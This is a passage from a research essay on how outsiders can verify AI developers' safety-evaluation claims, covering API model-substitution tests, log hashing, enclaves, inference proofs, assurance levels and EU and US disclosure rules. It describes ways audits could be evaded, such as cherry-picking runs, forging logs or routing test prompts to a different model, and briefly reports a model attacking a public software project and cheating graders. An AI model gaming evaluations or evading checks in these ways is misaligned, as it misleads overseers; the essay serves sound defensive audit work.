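A reviewer who uses a model through an API, a connection to somebody else's servers, sees only the model's name and its outputs. Resellers are a particular risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial APIs for leading models and found that some made deceptive claims about which model they served. *KBF* (2026) found that 7 of 28 such services were statistically inconsistent with the model they advertised. Reviewers should avoid resellers, and even with an official API they may want to check that the model is still the one the developer tested.

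Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could often name their family, but gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make them claim to be a different model.

Statistical tests work better. They start from the assumption that the API serves the expected model and look for outputs that would be very unlikely if it did. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the expected model on their own machine and calculate how surprising it finds each response from the API. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the expected model gave it. For a whole response,

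z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise.

An honest provider might use a different temperature, which would shift every response a little. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the z scores are centered on zero. It then raises an alarm if more than about five to eight of 200 responses have z above 3, with the exact limit depending on the model and settings.

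On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model secretly answered 10% of the requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees.

The test's failures matter more for safety reviews than its successes. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long responses from the developer's own platform, the test detected this release at most 7% of the time, even when the release answered a quarter of the requests. An earlier checkpoint would probably resemble the model at least as closely as the previous release did. The test can also flag harmless changes. When a service added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

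A bigger obstacle is that the reviewer needs the weights of the expected model, which developers of closed models don't share. *KBF* avoids this by comparing an API's answers to obscure factual questions with answers collected earlier from a trusted source. An evaluator could collect such answers during the pre-release test and ask the same questions again after release. The method detected all 155 substitutions its researchers tried, but these were swaps that would save a provider money, so they don't show that it would detect two weeks of extra training.

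Compressed versions of a model are also difficult to detect. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's outputs from those of a copy stored with fewer bits, and the programs did no better than guessing. Log-probabilities allow a stronger test, but not every provider supplies them, which is another reason to ask for AL2.

All these methods assume that the provider treats the reviewer like any other user. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the model it claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Hardware or cryptographic proof would be stronger, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

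### How long to keep a checkpoint

Charnock and colleagues call for stable access, meaning continued use of the same model after newer versions replace it, so that outsiders can repeat a test.

A developer should probably keep a tested checkpoint for as long as anyone relies on the result, including the whole time the released model is in use and any later period in which the developer cites the score for comparison. In the o3 case, Epoch's result came four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the corrected FrontierMath problems came about 18 months after the announcement. Testing the December preview on the corrected problems would have required access to the checkpoint in the summer of 2026.

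Keeping an old model usable is harder than storing it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but the software and hardware that ran it have to remain available too. Storing copies also creates a risk of theft, which is a particular concern for helpful-only versions. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting old checkpoints and loading them only for an approved test. OpenAI already encrypts Astra's checkpoints.

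In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This strong promise makes later research on those models possible, but many safety results come from helpful-only versions and early snapshots, which it doesn't cover. Keeping the weights also doesn't let outsiders run them. A reviewer would want a promise that names the tested checkpoints and explains how to request a rerun.

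### When logs can replace access, and access can replace logs

Logs are enough to answer questions about what already happened, such as whether the grader accepted a cheat. A single authentic log can establish that a model did something dangerous at least once.

Logs can't replace access to the model when the claim is that it is unable to do something. They can weaken such a claim, for example by showing that attempts ran out of tokens or ended in refusals, but only a new run can show what the model would have done under different conditions.

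Access to the model can replace the original logs when the reviewer wants to know what the model can do now. If the model scores high enough with the reviewer's own scaffold, that refutes a claim of low capability, whatever the developer's logs contain. A reviewer who has the checkpoint, the tasks and the setup can also produce new logs, and most broken tasks will show up in those too.

New logs are a poor substitute for the original ones when the behaviour is rare. Mythos 5 attacked a public software project in only one of the 122 runs in UK AISI's July tests. If the true rate is 1 in 122, there is a 37% chance that another 122 runs would not show the behaviour. Access to the model also cannot reveal test runs that the developer chose not to report.

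## Whether the submitted record is complete and authentic

A reviewer who regrades the 500 logs of the invented cyber test and gets 12% has confirmed only that the developer scored those logs correctly. The result could still be misleading. The developer may have left out other runs of the same test. Somebody may have edited the logs, for example by deleting the final submission from a successful attempt. Or the logs may be genuine but come from a different model or setup, such as a weaker checkpoint or a version with its safeguards on.

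An edited or mislabelled log contains false information that a reviewer might find. Omitted runs are harder to detect because every file the reviewer receives can still be accurate.

### Choosing among true results

Suppose the model's real success rate on the 100 tasks is 21%, just above the developer's 20% threshold, and that attempts are independent. One run's score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so it has a 27% chance of falling below 20% by luck. If the developer does five runs and publishes the lowest score, the chance rises to about 80%.

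Runs with different setups offer even more choice. Suppose the developer had done these four:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Command line, 2 million tokens per attempt | 12% |
| The same, with a longer time limit | 15% |
| The same, with clearer task instructions | 18% |
| The same, with context compaction | 23% |

An engineer could defend any of these setups. The average is 17%, but a developer that submitted only the first run would report 12% and leave out the one result above the threshold. The logs, settings and description of the method it submitted would all be accurate.

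*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Developers want high scores there, and the site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. It had not announced this policy. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

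Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted Cohere's models to measure the effect. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so chance can explain the whole gap, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have benefited. Two different candidates for another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

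Companies have to choose between candidates, and some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove the part due to luck. The same applies when a developer tests several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and releases the one with the lowest score. That choice is reasonable, but the developer should test the checkpoint again before publishing a figure.

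It is hard to tell how common selective reporting is in safety evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

### Plans, labels and bills

Registering the test in advance limits the developer's freedom to choose which results to report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice, and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before setting up the model. The hypothetical developer could register its tasks, number of runs, exclusion rules and threshold with somebody outside the company. If a registered run had no published result, a reviewer would know to ask for it.

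Registration can't reveal unregistered runs, such as a trial the week before to find which plan would give a low score. It is also hard to combine with elicitation, which works by trial and error. The developer could leave the tuning unregistered and register only the final run, on tasks it hadn't used for tuning.

The purpose labels in the minimum run record help only if the developer commits to them before it knows the score. Otherwise, it could relabel a final run that scored 23% as a "debugging run".

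Computing and billing records can reveal runs that are missing from the folder. The invented test used at most 2 million tokens in each of 500 attempts, or at most 1 billion in total. If the bill shows 4 billion, the developer needs to explain the difference. The token counts in the logs should also add up to the billed total, so deleting part of a log would create a mismatch.

This check works best when an outside evaluator has bought access from a provider, because the provider issues the bill. A developer that tests its own model keeps both sets of records, and a billion tokens may be hard to notice among its other work. Brundage and colleagues call tracking computing power "compute accounting" and consider it technically difficult. They expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to take a company's claims about compute on trust. For the highest levels, they also suggest randomly sampling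 logs and rewarding whistleblowers. They want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash can identify a log as exactly as it identifies a checkpoint. At the end of the invented run, the harness could hash each of the 500 logs and build a Merkle tree by repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one was left. Publishing this last hash would commit the developer to all 500 logs without revealing any of them. The developer could later hand over log 317 with nine other hashes from the tree, and anyone could check that the log belonged to the original set.

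Publishing hashes of the logs takes almost no effort and exposes any edit made after publication. But a developer could fabricate the logs before hashing them. Hashes reveal omitted runs only if the developer must also publish a numbered entry whenever a run starts, so that an abandoned run leaves a start without a result. Even then, someone could disable the part of the software that publishes these entries.

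A digital signature identifies who vouches for a log. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts because the signer is the party that might be cheating. That is a good reason not to treat a developer's signature as proof that its logs are true. The signature still stops the developer from later disowning a log, and a signature from an outside evaluator or a cloud provider would be stronger evidence.

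### Hardware that attests to a run

Some processors can run software in an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The chip measures the software inside and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks this way. The developer sends in encrypted weights, and the auditor encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links hashes of the weights, code and questions to the score.

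The reviewer then knows which model and which test produced the figure, so this method detects altered scores and substituted models. It also hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. It ran on ordinary processors because the enclave could not use a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a roughly 48-fold difference between the enclave and the GPU. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, one machine would take about 17 years to process the billion tokens of the invented test. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI have taken part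 in a trial with such GPUs, but only on small systems that were not in production.

Users of an enclave have to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. The enclave also attests only that a task ran exactly as written, which doesn't show whether the task itself was broken. A developer might still start the test five times and submit the lowest result, unless the public log lists every start.

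### Proofs of model outputs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular output from a particular prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system, which omits the zero-knowledge part and suits models with public weights. Song's FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the computation.

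| System | Model size reached | Cost | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 70–95 times normal processing of the same text | By default, one token after a passage of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times normal computation, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Every token of a reply, including the random sampling |
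| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with trials on models of up to 30 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on the smallest model | A random sample of the computation and tokens |

The range for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Song gives almost the same figure, 71–93 times. FlashProve does not check random sampling, according to Solberg, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In a safety test, cutting a reply before the answer could turn a success into a failure.

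FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary serving isn't exactly repeatable. In one set of texts, the most probable token differed between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the ordinary model at 13.7% of positions, but Sable's version scored only 1.4 points lower on MMLU (81.8% versus 83.2%). The differences could matter more in a long agent task, so a developer would have to run the safety test on the provable version. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the result applied to the model that customers use.

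Checking only part of the computation is much faster but gives a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a whole computation by Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. With its default settings, FlashProve-Next accepts a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

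Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the provider has run the full computation. A developer that wants a low danger score could have reason to make such changes even though they save no money, since changing a few tokens of a command may be enough to make an attack fail. This kind of partial check is therefore poorly suited to dangerous-capability tests.

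At Sable's price, proving the billion tokens of the invented test would cost about $16,000 for a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable couldn't do it yet in practice, because one attempt can use 2 million tokens and the longest sequence in Solberg's tests had 16,384. A billion tokens would also need about 244,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens each, and without zero knowledge, about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal secret weights.

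Even a perfect proof of the model's outputs doesn't show that the model's inputs were authentic. In the invented test, the developer could make the model fail by replacing the test server's replies with false "connection refused" messages, then prove that the model produced every output in those failed runs. The proof doesn't cover the grader either.

Sable limits one kind of selection. Its proofs include the random seed used for sampling, which someone other than the model's provider can choose. If the reviewer supplies the seeds, the developer can't rerun the same setup until the model happens to fail, but it could still try several setups and submit the one with the lowest score.

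### What each assurance level assumes

Since no single method covers all three failures, an auditor has to combine several and be clear about what remains on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Higher levels require more access and leave fewer assumptions unchecked:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about tests | Remaining assumption |
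|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The auditor's own tests through an API, some internal information | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records, repeats of some internal tests | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access, continuous monitoring, logs with cryptographic proof of origin | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
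| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

The costs are loose estimates from January 2026. At that time, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company determined to cheat, and they suggest countries might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

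They list cherry-picked evaluation results among the problems that AAL-2 can detect. It probably can if the developer leaves its unfavourable runs in the files. But they also say that AAL-2 can't detect long-running concealment or problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, so a developer that hid or deleted those runs might well go undetected.

Repeating the test would not reliably expose the selection either. Suppose the real success rate is 21% and the developer published a lucky 19%. The auditor's rerun would come out two points higher on average, but the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. But the rerun would have a 73% chance of reaching the 20% threshold. If it did, the auditor would have good reason to question the claim without proving that the developer hid anything.

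### When an independent test is better value

For claims about what a model can do, an independent test should usually come before heavy verification because it takes less computing. If a proof takes at least 41 times as much computing as the original run, a reviewer could use the same amount to repeat the invented test about 40 times. The average of 40 runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on these tasks, small enough to place a true rate of 21% above the threshold whatever the developer had left out. The reviewer could also use some of that computing on a better scaffold.

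A new independent test is less convincing when the claim concerns a past event, since it can't establish what a model did last July. A reviewer who reaches the model through the developer's API also has to trust that the API serves the right model, which attestation and proofs can confirm. Sometimes an independent test can't happen because the evaluator won't reveal its questions and the developer won't hand over its weights. An enclave could let them run the test anyway.

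Computing may also be a small part of the total cost. The estimated $16,000 for proving the invented test is far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-1 audit to cost, although proofs for a larger model would cost more.

Once proofs can handle logs of this length, sampling could greatly reduce the computing they require. The developer would publish the hashes of all 500 logs, and the reviewer would then choose 25 at random and ask for proofs of those. The developer would have to forge 50 logs, turning successes into failures, to lower a true score of 22% to 12%. The sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one forgery. Even if each proof took 50 times as much computing as the original attempt, the 25 proofs together would take only about two and a half times as much as running the whole test.

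## What developers disclose, what rules require and what may be withheld

Hashes, proofs and audits are useful only if a reviewer has evidence to check. Developers publish very little raw evidence, and the rules mostly require them to describe their tests, not to provide the records.

### How much developers publish

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 public evaluation results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the settings a reader would need to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature and the output token limit. For agent tests, they also checked a few more fields, such as the evaluation plan and its limits. Even by this low standard, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the settings. None of the agent results came with an evaluation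 plan or its limits.

Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published a result for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied 0.0%.

These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The data came from test software, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting mentioned only in the text of a system card may count as missing. Most of the benchmarks also have nothing to do with safety. The audit is stronger evidence that the settings are hard to find than that developers never state them.

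Missing settings matter most when two results disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, but readers can't tell which without the settings. Such comparisons are rare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. None of the 635 benchmark records linked to a preregistration.

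### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, calls for much more and deals directly with safety tests. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups. The team revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | What the report should contain | What a reviewer would still lack |
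|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, one example question with an answer | The other questions |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, scoring method, origin of the answer key, details of the graders | Grading code, item-level data |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, token limits | Scaffold code, logs of the tuning runs |
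| Performance | Average or best score, error bars, number of runs, results under other conditions | Logs of the final runs |
| Baselines | Human scores and how the testers recruited people, or the reason for having none | Each person's answers |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, time for review before release, disagreements | Records of the internal discussion |

For each criterion, a report gets one point for meeting it, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's creators published human scores and the developer leaves them out of its report, the report gets no credit. This is strict, but it saves readers from collecting the evidence from many places. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

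The hypothetical developer's claim, "12%, below our 20% threshold", would get half a point each on at most two STREAM criteria, those for the average score and the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, and the developer could then meet many of the other criteria in about a page. It would have to state the number of tasks (100), the attempts at each task (five), the checkpoint tested, the token limit per attempt (2 million), the size of the error bars, and that the safeguards were off.

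That page would be a big improvement because it would help readers judge the method. They could ask whether 2 million tokens were enough and whether the developer had kept training the model after the test. But they couldn't use it to regrade the results, or to find 15 broken tasks or a grader that rejects valid answers, because none of STREAM's 28 criteria requires full logs or grading code.

### How three reports scored

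Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. All three had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before the group settled disagreements. The group then sent the results to the companies for comment.

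Reporting varied a lot between companies, and between tests from the same company. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying the others.

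No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

Reed and colleagues show how much omissions can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

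In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. Although SecureBio had not yet made its recommendation, OpenAI could have warned readers that it had used the easier format.

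Reporting seems to have improved since then. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives enough detail about one biology test for a reader to work out how many questions the model refused or avoided. But the totals don't show which questions these were, so the reader can't check whether they were the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's autumn card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also names the model tested, as STREAM recommends.

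### What the European Union requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, matters only to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission says there are a small number of these providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

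A company that signs the Code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it releases the model. The evidence on evaluations must include:

- all results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation
- comparisons between model versions and between test settings, and with people where that makes sense
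- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- any attempt that matters for understanding a particular risk

Because the Code requires developers to report "all results", the invented developer would have broken it by testing four setups, scoring between 12% and 23%, and reporting only the 12%. The AI Office might never find out, but the developer could not defend the omission as an ordinary editorial choice.

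Five samples are only enough to reveal common faults. If the model had refused in 150 of the 500 attempts, five random logs would have an 83% chance of including at least one refusal. For a behaviour that appears in five of the 500 logs, the chance is about 5%. There is also a 53% chance that none of the five logs would show a successful attempt, in which case the AI Office couldn't check whether the model had cheated.

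The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it could reasonably argue that regrading needs all 500. Under the Code, the developer picks the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that the choice was random. To avoid this, the AI Office could have the developer publish hashes of all the logs, then choose the log numbers itself.

The part of the Code on evaluation evidence doesn't mention grading code, complete logs or a list of all runs. It does require tests to be reproducible, and a developer would struggle to show that they are without keeping these materials.

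The Code is stricter about how developers run their tests. Developers must try at least as hard to draw out a capability as the attackers they are worried about would, and their test teams need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless they have searched for qualified ones and failed to appoint any, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable.

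To use the second exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A broken task or a low token limit could lower a score and so help the developer avoid the outside test that might have found the fault. The Code reduces this danger by also requiring that the safety margin be wide and that there be no other reason to think the risk has grown.

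The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Companies only have to publish summaries for the public, and only where necessary. This division is reasonable if the regulator can use what it receives. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, because it needs staff who can read the samples and know when to ask for more.

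From 2 August 2026, the Commission can also use legal powers to request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for information could presumably cover the grading code and logs that the Model Report leaves out, and access to the model would let the Commission rerun the evaluation. A developer can meet such requests only if it has kept the files and the checkpoint.

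### State and federal rules in the United States

Under California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

How much this helps a reviewer depends on what counts as evidence. If a summary of test results counts, officials can check whether a company did what it promised, but not whether its 12% figure is right. If they can also see item-level data and logs, they can regrade the test. California still has to decide basic questions about applying the law, including how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be. Ziosi also concludes that the state needs to strengthen the organisations that would do the evaluations, because a right to verify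 is of little use without people who know how to verify.

The federal government has focused on access to models. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. The government could use this time to test a model with its own setup, but it would also need the developer's tasks, harness and scaffold to rerun the developer's test.

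Outsiders can't tell whether the government also gets those records. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes the arrangement as a confidential process. Some secrecy about test results is easy to justify, but a list of the kinds of records developers hand over would reveal very little.

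Congress could require such arrangements by law. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, from the U.S. House, is one attempt at a federal law, but as a draft it gives reviewers no right to see anything.

### Voluntary terms for evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter on how to do it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the companies, be open about their methods and findings, and have the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and should not retaliate against evaluators.

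The condition on openness matters most for raw evidence. The signatories want evaluators to be free to publish their findings "and evidence". Companies could still redact material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a time-limited process. METR did not have this freedom to publish when it reviewed the gpt-oss study.

The letter doesn't specify which records evaluators should publish, and "critical interests in intellectual property" could cover a scaffold, a set of prompts or a whole log. The signatories offer the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down such conditions, and link to Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. If evaluators agree on terms in advance, a company finds it harder to offer each one a worse deal than the last.

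The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is much shorter. It has two pages and describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

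In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An audit of controls is different from a check of results. The auditor of the invented developer could confirm that the company tests every model for cyber capability, that a second team reviews the tests and that the directors receive a report. All of that could be true even if 15 of the 100 tasks were broken. To find out whether the testing works, and not just whether it takes place, an auditor should regrade at least one important test from the logs. The companies agreed on the dates in December without committing to provide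 such records or to publish the auditors' findings.

| Terms | Status | Evidence they reach | What they leave out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary standard | Description of the method, one example question | Logs, grading code, item-level data |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | All relevant results and at least five random samples per test, for the AI Office | Grading code, complete logs, list of runs |
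| California's SB 53 | State law | Evidence behind a company's risk practices | How detailed the frameworks must be |
| June executive order | Voluntary | The model, for 30 days before release | Whether officials also get the test records |
| Letter on embedded evaluators | Proposal | What senior staff can see, with a right to publish evidence | Which records evaluators should publish |
| White House accord | Voluntary | What auditors need to assess the controls | Which records they get, and when they must finish |

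### Reasons to withhold, and what to offer instead

Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The post starts from the principle that evaluators should share as much as possible, then lists three kinds of material they may have to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting around safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. It also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer as audiences.

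ISED's list doesn't include trade secrets, but developers raise them often, and the signatories of the September letter accept them as grounds for redaction along with security and privacy. Each reason applies to different files in the invented test:

| Reason | What it covers | What the developer can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Working attacks in the logs | Redacted logs for the public, full logs for a government institute |
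| Contamination | Tasks and hidden strings | Synthetic or retired examples, and a private set that an outside body keeps |
| Trade secrets | Scaffold code and prompts | Confidential inspection, with a public statement of what the inspector checked |
| Security | Weights, jailbreaks, details of the company's systems | A supervised reading room, tests on the developer's own servers |
| Privacy | Names of staff, customers or study participants | Codes in place of names |

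Synthetic examples are the easiest of these to publish but the least useful for checking a result. Readers can use them to see what kind of questions the model faced and roughly how hard they were, but not to find mistakes in the real questions. ISED suggests providing synthetic examples with an account of how the evaluators created and validated the real dataset.

Redacting a real example is usually better. McCaslin and colleagues give a fictional question about modifying a dangerous pathogen and black out the pathogen's name, the property to enhance and the steps of the protocol. They leave the question's structure visible and note that the missing steps run to about 600 words, so a reader can see that the model had to write a detailed protocol. A developer could do the same for whole logs, marking each cut with its length and reason. Someone outside the company should be able to see the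 original and overrule the cut, because otherwise the developer could label an embarrassing passage as hazardous.

Contamination is a good reason to keep tasks from the public, but not from a reviewer who promises to keep them secret. ISED warns that developers can generate new training data from any questions that become public, so evaluators may have to hold back a large share of a test set, though how large is still under debate. The post also proposes comparing scores on the public and private parts, since a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen those questions.

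This comparison needs a large test. If the invented developer kept only 20 of its 100 tasks private, and the model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, a score of 12% on those 20 would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect modest contamination. The developer also needs to keep the tasks secret only while it is using them, so it could publish them afterwards, apart from any dangerous content.

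For trade secrets, Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish what they can and show the rest to an independent third party, which publicly confirms that the elicitation followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for such statements in place of sensitive details. The statements are more useful when they are specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "An outside expert reviewed our method." They would learn more if a named institute reported that it had read the scaffold code, run the grader on all 500 logs and also got 12%. They would still have to trust the institute, but they would know what it had checked.

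A reading room is a supervised workspace, physical or virtual, where reviewers can open files but not copy them. It would suit the full logs of a dangerous-capability test if reviewers could also run the grader and their own scanners there. However, the company might watch which files reviewers open and learn what they suspect. The EU Code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission, and the same rule should apply to searches in a reading room.

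### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about publishing logs, beyond protecting their business. Publishing a dangerous log is irreversible, and safe redaction takes a lot of work. If the 500 invented logs averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 300 hours to read all 5 million words. Judge models could do most of the reading, but even one attack they missed would become public. Giving the full logs to one trusted institute is safer and takes less work than preparing them for everyone.

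Companies that publish more expose themselves to more criticism. Reed and colleagues chose three reports to score because they were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies received no score because they had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare. A company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. A rule that covers every leading developer is probably the best answer, since a voluntary standard leaves the most open companies at a disadvantage.

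Developers can also fairly object to rigid forms. ISED warns that overly strict reporting rules may encourage gaming or hold back better methods. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of tying a decision to one score. They still want companies to publish in advance what kind of evidence would raise their risk estimates, but would leave them free to change their minds later. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that departs from its own list has to explain why.

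None of these arguments justifies withholding the most basic information. Knowing the temperature setting or token limit would hardly help an attacker, and a table of 500 scores reveals no test questions. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. A developer should therefore have to give a reason for leaving out the token limit, just as it would for redacting an attack.

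## Whether a standard submission format is feasible

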